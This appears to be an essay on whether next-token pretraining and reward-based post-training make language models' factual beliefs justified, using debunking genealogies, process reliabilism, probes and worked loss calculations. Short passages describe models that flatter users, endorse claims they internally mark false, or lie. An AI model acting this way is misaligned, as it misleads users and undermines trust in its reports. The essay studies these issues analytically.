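# Whether Training for Predictive Accuracy Vindicates the Beliefs of Learned Models

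## How a belief's origin can support or undermine it

Epistemologists often ask whether the way a person came to hold a belief bears on whether they should keep it. Philosophers call an account of how a belief arose a genealogy. A debunking genealogy removes or weakens the reason to hold a belief by showing that its origin has no suitable link to the truth. A vindicating genealogy supports a belief by showing that the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs.

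Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give the question a new application. Developers train them first to predict text and then to give answers that earn a reward. The trained models will give the boiling point of ethanol or the date of a treaty, and many of their answers are true. The training might explain why the answers are true, or it might explain only why they sound right. Telling which requires some idea of when a belief's origin counts in its favour. Philosophers have worked on that through arguments that debunk or vindicate particular beliefs, and through process reliabilism, a general theory on which a belief's history settles whether it is justified.

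### Debunking and vindicating genealogies

Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* discusses a widely used example that the philosopher Richard Joyce devised in 2006. In it, one pill makes whoever swallows it believe that Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo, and another makes them believe that he lost. You have always believed, correctly, that he lost, and then you find out that someone once slipped you the "lost" pill. Joyce thinks you should now doubt your belief. This seems right, because although the discovery doesn't show that the belief is false, the pill would have had the same effect on you whoever had won, so your having the belief is no longer evidence of who did.

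Suppose you look at a thermometer on a kitchen wall in good light, read 18 degrees, and believe that the kitchen is at 18 degrees. The temperature of the kitchen caused your belief by moving the column of liquid that you saw. This history supports the belief, because in a warmer room you would have read a higher number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Armstrong used the comparison with a thermometer in 1973 to build an account of knowledge, on which a belief that amounts to knowledge indicates the truth as a good thermometer indicates the temperature.

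A theory's origin can also support or discredit it. Stamatiadis-Bréhier (2025), in *Political Genealogies for Conspiracy Theories, Debunked*, compares two theories about secret plots. Antisemites fabricated the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, which discredits the theory it presents, while reporters uncovered the Watergate conspiracy by ordinary journalistic methods, which supports theirs.

(Some philosophers use "vindicate" more loosely. Queloz, in *Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering*, argues that a genealogy can vindicate by tracing something to an important practical need. A need can show that a concept is worth having, which is a different thing from showing that beliefs framed in that concept are true. The second is what counts for factual claims.)

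Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the debunking argument its standard form:

1. S's belief that p comes from process X. (Kahane calls this the causal premise.)
2. Process X does not track the truth about p. (This is the epistemic premise.)
3. So S's belief that p is unjustified.

Kahane calls a process that fails the second premise "off track". His clearest example is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. A predictable process can also be off track, as with a doting mother who would admire her son whatever he did.

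Anyone who judges a belief by its origin is likely to be accused of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim because of its source instead of examining the case for it. The accusation is often fair. Kahane's example is the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation grew out of a painful skin disease that reportedly causes self-loathing. Even if they did, Marx gave reasons for those views, and a critic has to find something wrong with the reasons.

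A careful debunker avoids the charge by concluding only that S is not justified in believing p, which leaves open whether p is true. Learning that your belief has an off-track source, one that doesn't track the truth, gives you an undermining defeater, which removes your grounds for the belief without giving you evidence against it. Some theories hold that you were justified until you found out, but hardly any hold that you are justified afterwards. The careful debunker also reads the causal premise strictly, because every belief has irrelevant causes somewhere in its past. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no objection to relativity. Kahane therefore requires that nothing that tracks the truth also help explain the belief. If the disease merely drew Marx's attention to alienation, and he then found good reasons that sustained his belief,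 the debunking fails.

Debunking therefore works best against beliefs that rest on intuition alone. When a language model writes out a proof, a reader can check the steps without considering where they came from. But if the model only states the year of a treaty, there are no steps to check, so the reader has to judge the statement mostly by how the model came to produce it.

The best-known debunking arguments concern morality. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, addresses realists about value, who hold that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. She argues that natural selection has thoroughly shaped human values. If selection had no relation to the realist's independent truths, then trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would arrive only by luck. The realist can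 reply that there was a relation, because ancestors who grasped the truth about value did better. Street calls this the tracking account, and she thinks the simpler adaptive link account is better. On that account, people came to judge that they should help those who had helped them because this judgement led our ancestors to act in ways that left more descendants, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot surface, whether or not the judgement was true.

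The two accounts can compete over almost any belief, and which one is correct can differ by subject even when the same process produced the beliefs. Sinclair points out that people plausibly evolved the ability to judge where boulders are at least in part because those judgments tracked where the boulders were. So natural selection may have tracked the truth about boulders but not about duties. Likewise, there is no reason to expect a single verdict on everything a language model learns in training.

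Sinclair reports wide agreement on a minimal reading of "does not track the truth", which applies to a process if one can explain the resulting belief without invoking or assuming that it is true. He then shows that meeting this condition isn't enough to make a belief unjustified. You are justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunrise hasn't happened and so can't have caused your belief. The belief is presumably justified because the Earth's steady rotation explains both the sunrises you have seen and the one to come. A debunker must therefore show that the fact didn't help cause the belief and also rule out indirect connections of this kind. This is harder than it looks, and some philosophers doubt that debunkers often manage it. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, argues that using origins to undermine a belief's justification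 is less promising than it first seems.

### Process reliabilism and sensitivity

Debunkers rely, sometimes without stating it, on the principle that a belief's justification depends on the kind of process that produced it. Goldman (1979) turned that principle into a theory in *What Is Justified Belief?* He noticed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation yield unjustified beliefs and have a high rate of error. Perception, memory and good reasoning yield justified beliefs, and their results are mostly true. This led him to process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that formed it tends to yield true beliefs.

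Justification then comes in degrees, as reliability does. If Jones thinks he has just seen a mountain goat, he is better justified when he got a good look from 30 yards than when he caught a glimpse from far away, because glimpses mislead more often. Perfect reliability isn't required, so a justified belief can be false. The believer also doesn't have to be able to defend it. Someone who learned a fact from excellent evidence and has since forgotten the evidence may still be justified. This makes the theory a natural one to try on language models, which generally cannot retrieve the documents that shaped a given answer.

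Goldman had to refine the idea because a process can work properly and still produce false beliefs if it starts from false ones. If someone learns the wrong year for Lincoln's birth, a good memory will return the wrong year later, and sound reasoning from false premises can likewise reach false conclusions. Goldman therefore separated processes that take no beliefs as input, such as perception, from processes that do, such as memory and inference. He judges perception by its reliability, meaning how often its results are true. He judges memory and inference by their conditional reliability, meaning how often their results are true when their inputs are true. A belief produced by memory or inference is justified only if the input beliefs were justified too.

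A memory that preserves 98 of every 100 beliefs intact has excellent conditional reliability. But if only half of the beliefs stored in it are true, about half of the beliefs it returns will be false.

Goldman considers a person in roughly this position, who reasons flawlessly from beliefs some of which are unjustified. He grants that such a person is justified in one sense, having done as well as anyone could from that starting point. He calls the corresponding view "Terminal-Phase Reliabilism", because it counts only the last stage of a belief's history, and he denies that this sort of justification is closely related to knowledge. On his account, knowledge requires at least one history of the belief that is sound all the way back to its first inputs.

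The theory that reliable processes justify beliefs has two well-known problems. One can describe the process behind any belief broadly or narrowly, and its reliability changes with the description. It is also unclear how anyone could show that a process is reliable without relying on its results, or on those of a similar process. Both problems are harder to solve when the believer is a machine trained on the same books from which its makers learned much of what they know.

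A second way to connect belief and truth, which comes from Robert Nozick, applies to a single belief rather than a type of process. A belief is sensitive if the believer, using the same method, would not have held it had it been false. Your belief about the kitchen thermometer is sensitive, but the pill-induced belief about Waterloo isn't. Sensitivity cannot be a requirement on all justified belief, because every false belief automatically fails it, and Goldman seems right that some false beliefs are justified. It works better as a diagnostic, since learning that a belief would have been held even if false gives us a reason to ask what else connects it to the facts.

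Stamatiadis-Bréhier discusses a less obvious case of beliefs that lack the right connection to the facts. Someone grows up in a closed neo-Nazi community and believes what the trusted people around them believe. Trusting those around you is generally a reliable way to learn, and the person's beliefs are stable and could not easily have been different. But the facts don't explain why the community holds its doctrines. On explanationism, the view he favours, the beliefs are debunked because the facts don't explain them in the right way. The verdict can therefore depend heavily on conditions upstream of the believer, who may have done nothing wrong, and a language model depends on such conditions to an extreme degree.

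### The making of a language model

Developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and run a neural network over it. The network is a program with billions of adjustable numerical settings called weights, and at each point in the text it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In this stage, called pretraining, an automatic procedure gradually changes the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The loss is high when the network confidently predicts the wrong tokens. The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. Developers train it further on sample conversations, have people rate its answers, fit a second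 model (the reward model) to the ratings, and adjust the weights so that the answers score higher. Models now produce much of the training material themselves. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has Claude write practice conversations and rank possible responses. For some tasks developers can use a checked reward, which is based on a test of the answer, such as running code or using a proof checker, rather than on anyone's impression of it.

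### The vindicating argument for models

What it takes for a model to have a belief at all is a question of its own. If "belief" can stand provisionally for whatever state lies behind a model's steady answer to a factual question, the case in favour of such beliefs runs like this:

1. Pretraining lowers a model's loss when the model gives more probability to the words that people actually wrote.
2. What people write about a subject depends to a large extent on the facts about it, because people look, measure, calculate and correct one another.
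3. So, other things being equal, a model that represents the facts will predict the text better than one that does not, and pretraining will tend to produce models that represent them.
4. Post-training preserves or strengthens this tendency, because raters and automatic tests favour correct answers.
5. So the process that forms a model's factual beliefs tends to yield true beliefs.
6. A belief is justified if the process that formed it tends to yield true beliefs.
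7. So a trained model's factual beliefs are, in general, justified.

The first premise is close to a description of the training procedure, and the sixth is Goldman's theory. Nearly all the dispute is about steps 2 to 4.

The common remark that a language model "only predicts the next token" doesn't show that truth has nothing to do with its output, so it isn't enough to dismiss the argument. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same remark in the debate over whether such models have minds. It argues that an explanation from training displaces an explanation from reasoning only if the two compete and the first is better. Often they don't compete, because predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is doing a sum, and predicting the end of a syllogism about Socrates is drawing an inference. The same goes for truth, since the likely continuation of a sum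 is usually the correct one. The paper does allow that training can sometimes be a complete and competing explanation, as with a model's reports of conscious experience. The training text is full of people describing their experiences, so the model would produce such reports whether or not it had any experiences. In the terms above, the reports are insensitive. The vindicating argument has to show that a model's factual claims are more like the sums than like these reports.

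The objection from copied error challenges the second and third steps. Pretraining scores a model against what people wrote, so where writers share a mistake, the model that best predicts them will reproduce it. In Goldman's terms, pretraining resembles memory or inference more than perception. It takes other people's beliefs as input, so it can be at most conditionally reliable, and its results are only as well justified as those beliefs. A defender can answer that errors tend to vary while truths recur. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) offers some support. It observes that models tend to prefer the correct answer even when documents in their training text contradict one another, and it proposes that this happens because errors that follow no rule are harder for a model to accommodate than errors it can work out from the question. But the paper acknowledges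 that, on this explanation, training would not filter out a *coherent* false system, such as the beliefs of the closed community. Reynolds (2026) states in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that a model can inherit the benefit of people's past corrections only if the effects of those corrections survived the selection of the text and the training.

Step 4 faces the objection from distorting reward. A rater who cannot tell a correct answer from a persuasive one will reward both equally, and a rater who enjoys agreement will reward sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. This closely parallels Street's adaptive link account, since training reinforces an answer because it pleased someone, and its truth need not enter the explanation. Reynolds therefore expects feedback from human preferences to improve a model's conversational manner before it improves the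 link between its claims and the facts. *Are language models rational?* (2024) defends nearly the reverse position, that truth is not part of the standard of correctness for a merely pretrained model's internal states and becomes part of it only in later training, which can select those states for their contribution to truthfulness. Which position is closer to correct probably depends on the reward, since a proof checker that accepts only valid proofs selects for validity, and a customer's satisfaction may not.

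The remaining objection is that a model trained on text has no contact with the things the text is about. Reynolds gives the example of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". When a laboratory produces it with a calibrated instrument, the logs, standards or later tests can reveal an error. A text-only model can produce the same sentence because such numbers are common in reports of that type. The sentence has the same meaning in both cases and may be true in both, but if the lead in the sample doubled, only the laboratory's figure would change. Inherited reliability doesn't help with facts that nobody had written down when training ended. Search, sensors and the ability to run code restore a connection, but only for the tasks they serve. A model that runs its own program, reads the error message and fixes the fault is responding to something outside its training text, but this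 doesn't improve its estimate of the lead.

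## What counts as a belief in a trained model

A debunking or vindicating argument has to be about a particular belief. With people this is rarely a problem, because we usually know what someone believes before we ask how they came to believe it. In a language model, at least three different things could be called a "belief", and training affects each differently.

### One myth in three settings

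Suppose a base model has to continue a forum post that begins "Fun fact: we only use". People who write such posts are usually passing on the myth that we use only ten percent of our brains, so a good predictor gives a high probability to "ten percent". If the same model has to continue an encyclopedia entry that begins "The idea that humans use only ten percent of their brains is a", a good predictor favours "myth". If post-training has turned the model into an assistant and a user asks whether the figure is right, it will probably answer that it isn't.

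A base model gives the myth that we use only ten percent of our brains a high probability in a forum post and a low one in an encyclopedia article, and neither is a mistake. If four in five posts that start this way go on to repeat the myth, then 0.8 is the best possible probability for "ten percent", since it correctly forecasts what somebody will type and involves no error about brains. This makes it hard to identify the model's belief with the probabilities that the base model gives to continuations.

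You could instead look for an internal state that encodes whether a statement is true. The network's activations might mark the ten-percent claim as false in both the forum post and the encyclopedia, even when the model repeats the claim in the forum post. Training could produce such a marker if it helped prediction, but a model might also predict both texts well just by learning what forum posts and encyclopedias usually say.

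Another option is to count whatever a post-trained assistant asserts as a belief, but assertions can differ from internal states. An assistant that has learned to agree with people may endorse a myth when a user insists on it, even though the claim is still internally marked as false. Another may have learned a stock correction that raters liked, without having any internal marker for the claim.

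Pretraining directly optimizes the probabilities a model assigns to text, and it shapes internal states only insofar as they improve those probabilities. Post-training rewards a model for what it asserts. So if pretraining gives a model accurate probabilities, that supports its forecasts of text, but vindicating its beliefs about the brain, for example, requires a further argument. Similarly, if raters reward flattery, that casts doubt on what the assistant asserts, but its internal state may or may not have changed too.

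### Sceptics about model belief

Some writers doubt that any of these counts as a belief. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that, strictly speaking, a language model is a function from a sequence of tokens to probabilities for the next one, and that it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. He accepts talk of knowledge encoded in the function, but thinks it misleading to attribute beliefs to something completely passive. He finds the word "belief" more fitting as the system around the function becomes more elaborate.

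Another doubt is that something can carry information without believing anything. Hofweber and colleagues, in *Are language models rational?*, observe that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow has no beliefs about it. They are willing to grant that a model's internal states, unlike the snow, represent the world, but they doubt that this is enough for belief. Imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant is not a mistake if you aren't, but believing it is, even if the belief makes you more confident in the kitchen. Falsehood is a defect in a belief, whereas an internal state of a base model is defective only if it makes the predictions worse. A false picture of the world would therefore not be defective if it were simpler and predicted the text better.

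Hofweber and colleagues conclude that base models generally have no beliefs. Besides post-training for truthfulness, they think a camera might supply what these models lack, as might training on text that developers chose *because* it was true. They don't think text that merely happened to be true would be enough.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think that sceptics about LLM beliefs who appeal to the training objective confuse what a system was trained to do with how it does it. They compare training to natural selection, which left people able to track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. Training a model to predict text might likewise lead it to track the truth as a means to better prediction.

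This doesn't fully answer the point about the chef, since it shows that a model's states could track the truth, not that they are *supposed* to. For a reliabilist, though, that gap matters less than it seems, because Goldman asks how often a process yields truths, and a process can yield them often whatever its purpose. So someone deciding whether to rely on what a base model encodes about Paris can put off settling whether to call it a belief.

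Other defenders of model belief look to behaviour. On interpretationism, a thing has beliefs if ascribing them explains its behaviour well, as it does for people but not for apples. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies this view to models that produce new names and use them to refer to things, and argues that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues add that we ascribe beliefs to animals without supposing that those beliefs work exactly like ours.

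The behavioural evidence that models have stable, belief-like states has been getting stronger. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a single underlying belief state can predict a model's various outputs. It finds that this works well for highly capable models, but was not especially useful for describing early ones. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, reports that larger models more often give consistent answers when researchers elicit the same belief in several ways. A sceptic can accept these results and still deny that such states amount to belief, as the 2026 study acknowledges, but can no longer easily deny that the states are stable.

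### Four requirements for a belief-like state

People's beliefs show in their choices. You can test whether someone thinks P more likely than Q by letting them choose between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. You can't pay a language model, and it's unclear whether it would care about money. But researchers can inspect every number inside it, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs in those numbers. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that receives some of the model's internal activations as it processes a statement, but not the statement itself, and predicts whether the statement is true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for what a probe finds, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

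The first is accuracy. The representation should be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs, since we ascribe beliefs to explain why the model performs so well. Accuracy alone is a weak test. One team had found probes that separated true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy, but their data contained sentences like "Penguins can fly" and none like "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had been detecting something that only correlated with truth in the original data.

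Coherence requires the representation to stay consistent when a sentence is reworded or negated, and to extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". You can test this without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer should be sure that it is either even or odd. The weakness of this requirement is that many properties other than truth are just as coherent, such as being what most Westerners believe.

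Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, so that a probe developed on the locations of cities also works on the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity, because the direction that separates true from false can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. They call the requirement pragmatic and expect its application to change as the tools improve.

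To use a representation, a model must draw on it when producing its output. If a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain, but recommends a newspaper after a researcher edits its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, the change is evidence that the representation guided the original answer. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) looks for something similar in a model's behavior, by asking for its beliefs and its decisions in separate contexts and checking whether they fit.

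If accuracy is a condition for being a belief, then a trained model's beliefs must be fairly reliable, because an unreliable representation wouldn't qualify. This gives very little support to the fifth step of the vindicating argument, that the process behind a model's beliefs tends to yield true ones. If I call an instrument a thermometer only when it is accurate, then all thermometers are accurate, but I still don't know whether the instrument on my kitchen wall is. Whether a given model contains any state that meets the requirement is an empirical question, and Herrmann and Levinstein are open to the possibility that none does.

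The guarantee is also narrow. They compare their requirement to the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity, which holds that to interpret a stranger's language at all, you must assume that the speaker is right about most ordinary things, such as whether it is raining. You needn't assume that the speaker is right about monetary policy. Similarly, a researcher can check accuracy only on settled claims, which exclude the future of the economy, free will, and most unsettled science. On settled claims, "true" and "accepted by the scientific community" coincide. A representation of scientific acceptance could therefore pass every check and still be wrong wherever scientists are, and a belief's origin matters in such cases.

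The definition also makes it harder to debunk a model's beliefs. A model trained only on the writings of a closed community with false doctrines could be wrong about nearly everything we can check. If accuracy is a condition for belief, that model has no beliefs to debunk, even though its training is a clear case of a bad origin. Herrmann and Levinstein recognize the problem and suggest that for models trained on specially chosen text, it might be better to require that beliefs be reasonable given the training. They reject that standard for other models mainly because it is much harder to test. So accuracy makes most sense as a way of finding a model's beliefs, and their general reliability has to be shown separately.

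### Reading a credence off the next token

Beliefs come in degrees, and a model already produces probabilities, so it is tempting to read its credences directly from them. Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to do it. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of every reply that assents, such as "yes", "sure" or "I couldn't agree more". Call the sum as(p). Do the same for replies that dissent, and call that ds(p). Then the model's credence in p is

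cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Dividing by the combined probability of assent and dissent corrects for evasive replies. Suppose that, when asked about the ten-percent myth, a model gives a total probability of 0.1 to assent, 0.4 to dissent, and 0.5 to replies that avoid the question. Its credence is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. Without the division it would be 0.1, which is too low because half the probability went to replies unrelated to how strongly the model believes the claim.

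The formula deliberately does not require the credences in p and not-p to add up to 1, since a believer can be irrational. But if the model aims at truth, an argument the philosopher James Joyce gave in 1998 provides a reason to make them add up. Suppose the model has credence 0.8 in p and 0.5 in not-p. We can score each credence by the square of its distance from the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), so that lower totals are better. If p is true, the total is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29, and if p is false, it is 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89. With credences of 0.65 and 0.35, the totals would be 0.245 and 0.845, which are lower in both cases. Hofweber and colleagues think that a base model has no such reason, because it aims to match text in which people contradict one another.

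An acknowledged limit of the proposal is that it measures "revealed belief", meaning how the model would answer, and so fails for a model that can lie. For a base model, the formula still gives a number, but that number is a forecast of what a writer would put after the question, as in the forum and encyclopedia examples.

Actual models, like humans, fall short of perfect coherence. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that models cannot report credences that satisfy the basic axioms of probability. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds little exact coherence in models' internal representations of truth, and recommends treating coherence as a standard and measuring how far models are from it.

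### Coherence and revision in an artificial world

The most controlled study of how credences form in training is still Betz and Richardson (2023), *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*. They invented a tiny language with 200 names and two predicates that work like "is less than" and "is greater than". Fifteen simulated authors, whose consistent rankings of the named things partly agreed, wrote texts stating only what they believed. Betz and Richardson trained small language models from scratch on 60 such bodies of text. To measure a credence, they hid the predicate in a sentence and checked which one the model predicted.

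The trained models were inconsistent even though every author they learned from was consistent. Some models failed more than 15% of the tests of transitivity (if a is below b and b is below c, then a should be below c). Their credences also changed with the order in which they received the same information. One proposed explanation is that pretraining in effect takes a vote on each sentence separately, which can produce inconsistent beliefs. Suppose one author ranks three things a, b, c from lowest to highest, another ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Two of the three put a below b, two put b below c, and two put c below a. A model that learned these proportions exactly would be a perfect predictor of what a randomly chosen author will write. But if it also believed whatever more than half the authors said, its beliefs would form a cycle and violate transitivity.

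Betz and Richardson then had the models write new texts from their own strongest beliefs and train on those, mixed with some of the original sentences. This improved most measures of coherence. Next they introduced one sentence that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. The models that kept training on their own texts came to believe the new sentence fully and adjusted related beliefs roughly as probability theory recommends, though Betz and Richardson call them "noisy Bayesian agents" at best. When the models trained on the new sentence alone, their beliefs became badly incoherent.

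This is good evidence that next-token training can produce something organised like a system of beliefs, at least in a toy language. It is not evidence that the beliefs are true, because the experimenters generated the rankings at random, with no facts behind them. The self-training could not have connected the beliefs to facts either, since it drew only on the models themselves and the experimenters.

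Larger models trained on ordinary language revise their beliefs less tidily. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave two OpenAI models from 2024 various kinds of evidence along with a question. Good evidence raised the models' confidence and accuracy, but irrelevant evidence often lowered their confidence. When the older model, GPT-3.5, received misleading evidence on school mathematics problems, its average stated confidence rose from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from about 8% to 2%.

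### Knowledge, and reliability by context

If a model has beliefs, some of them may amount to knowledge, and opinion on this divides partly by profession. For *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 100 people, roughly half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists.

| | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Language models know things now | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
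| Language models could know things in theory | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

The rest were undecided or unclear. The answers predate today's models, and they are better evidence of what people in each field think knowledge requires than of anything about models. The definition most popular with philosophers, favoured by 62%, requires intellectual virtue. For a model, this would mean holding the belief only because of a concern for truth, a condition a base model could hardly meet. About half the computer scientists accepted true belief as sufficient for knowledge, while about half the philosophers rejected that view.

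Even true belief can be a demanding standard if it requires full consistency. Fierro and colleagues questioned a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. On a strict reading, the model therefore doesn't know that platypuses are mammals, but on a more practical reading it does, because "mammals don't lay eggs" works well enough most of the time.

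Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul credit models with "instrumental knowledge", and possibly with the kind of knowledge of the world that people have. They argue that a model's appropriate outputs are evidence that it has inferred the structure of a task, which may reflect the structure of the world. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reply that this treats something that is only a model as an agent.

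On Goldman's theory, whether a model's beliefs are justified may also depend on the context, since a model can be reliable when someone asks it directly about the ten-percent myth and unreliable when it is continuing a forum post. Judging by context requires defining the contexts in advance. If we identify the reliable contexts by checking where the model was right, its beliefs there will again be reliable by definition.

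## What next-token prediction rewards

The vindicating argument starts from the fact that a model lowers its loss by giving more probability to the words people actually wrote. But people write different things about many questions, and some of what they write is wrong. The formula for the loss determines what the best possible predictor does in that case.

Suppose a text consists of the tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T. At each position t, the model gives some probability p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) to the token that really came next, given the ones before it. The cross-entropy loss is

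L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over all T positions. A model that gives the right token probability 1 loses nothing there, because log 1 is 0. At probability 0.5 it loses 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and at 0.05 it loses 3.00. The loss has no upper limit, so it is very costly to treat something as nearly impossible when it then happens.

### When texts disagree

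Suppose that 70% of the texts that answer some question give a popular myth and 30% give the truth, and that the preceding words don't reveal which kind of text this is. To keep the sums short, let each answer be a single token. If the model puts probability q on the myth and 1 − q on the truth, its average loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

This is lowest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which happens only at q = 0.7.

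| Probability on the myth | Probability on the truth | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.11 |

The model in the last row gives the truth a probability of about 0.95. Its loss is only 0.05 nats on each of the three texts in ten that state the truth, but 3.00 nats on each of the other seven. Training would therefore move this model away from the truth until it gave the myth a probability of 0.7.

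Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the true probabilities, and "strictly proper" if no other report does as well. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) lists log loss among the strictly proper rules. Some reasonable-looking rules aren't proper, such as paying forecasters whatever probability they gave to the thing that happened. In the example above, a forecaster who thought the myth 70% likely to come next would expect a payment of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest at q = 1, so the forecaster would do best by reporting that the myth was certain.

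*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the general version of the result, in which the expected loss is the sum of two quantities. The first is a constant that measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the text's frequencies and is zero only when they match. In the example, the constant is 0.61, and the divergence adds 1.50 for the model that is nearly sure of the truth.

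Neither quantity depends on which answer is true. If you kept every text as it is and changed the facts so that the myth became true, all the numbers in the table would stay the same. Training for low loss is therefore truth-conducive about text, since it tends to produce accurate probabilities for what people write. Whether it is truth-conducive about the world depends on the text. If 95% of the texts had given the truth, then 0.95 on the truth would have been the best prediction, and the same procedure would have pushed the model towards it. (This describes an ideal predictor, and experiments on contradictory text can test how closely actual models resemble one.)

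### Frequencies in text and in the world

Text can also mislead when it contains no mistakes. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) points out that "a person dying" is more likely to appear in a body of text than "a person breathing". People breathe all the time, but breathing is too obvious to mention. Linguists call this reporting bias. Because of it, a model could match the frequencies in accurate text and still have the wrong frequencies for events.

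*Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes a related point with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. About 60% of the entries in a log of its tosses will be "heads". But if people who know the coin's bias write down their best guess for the next toss, nearly all of them will write "heads". A perfect predictor of the log therefore gives "heads" a probability of 0.6, while a perfect predictor of the guesses gives it almost 1. Both probabilities are accurate for the text being predicted, but only the first is useful for betting on the coin.

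The paper concludes that, unless developers train a separate estimator, the sound way to get a probability for an event is to have the model state one, as in "there is a 60% chance of heads". This seems right, but the model also produces the words "60%" by predicting tokens, so they are trustworthy only if training has made such statements match real frequencies. The credence formula of Hofweber and colleagues faces a more serious problem. It takes a model's confidence directly from the probabilities of its replies, so it would rate a model that had learned from the guesses as almost certain of heads.

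### How context changes the prediction

A model can usually tell what kind of text it is reading, which the 70/30 example ignored. Suppose that three quarters of the texts are rumour pages, which give the myth 90% of the time, and one quarter are encyclopedia pages, which give it 10% of the time. The myth still appears in 70% of the texts overall (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7). A model that ignores the source can't get its average loss below 0.61 nats. A model that recognises the source can put 0.9 on the myth in rumour pages and 0.9 on the truth in encyclopedia pages, which lowers its average loss to 0.33 nats.

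Pretraining strongly rewards a model for learning which sources say what, including which ones tend to be right. This helps the vindicating argument, because the model that looked committed to the myth will now give the truth a probability of 0.9 when it continues an encyclopedia page. But it is rewarded exactly as much per text for predicting the myth on the rumour pages, so the loss gives it no reason to treat the encyclopedia's version as the one it believes.

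A user might find a reason to believe a claim by comparing two of a model's probabilities for it. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) estimates whether a claim is factual by computing how probable a single model makes it after a description of factual statements and after a description of non-factual ones. Suppose these probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. Both are tiny, as they are for almost any particular sentence, but if factual and non-factual claims are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives the claim a 2 in 3 chance of being factual. The comparison can also cancel errors that change both probabilities by the same factor. For example, if an unusual name in the sentence halves both, the ratio is still 2 to 1. But the method can't remove mistakes in the factual-sounding texts themselves, because a model learns what follows a description of factual statements from texts that people presented as factual.

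### Calibration to text and calibration to fact

A model is calibrated to text if the continuations to which it gives 70% probability appear 70% of the time, and calibrated to fact if 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% probability are true. A model can be perfectly calibrated to text but badly calibrated to fact. Suppose there are a hundred questions like the one above, each with its own myth that 70% of texts repeat and no clue about the source. The ideal predictor gives each myth a probability of 0.7, matching its frequency in the texts. If we take those probabilities as credences in the myths, the predictor is 70% confident in each of a hundred false claims.

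Base models do surprisingly well by the factual standard on ordinary questions. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question from models of many sizes and grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was correct. They ran over 650 such experiments on trivia, difficult factual questions and mathematics. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with under a billion weights. Calibration did not depend on accuracy, because small models got more questions wrong than large ones but were also less confident.

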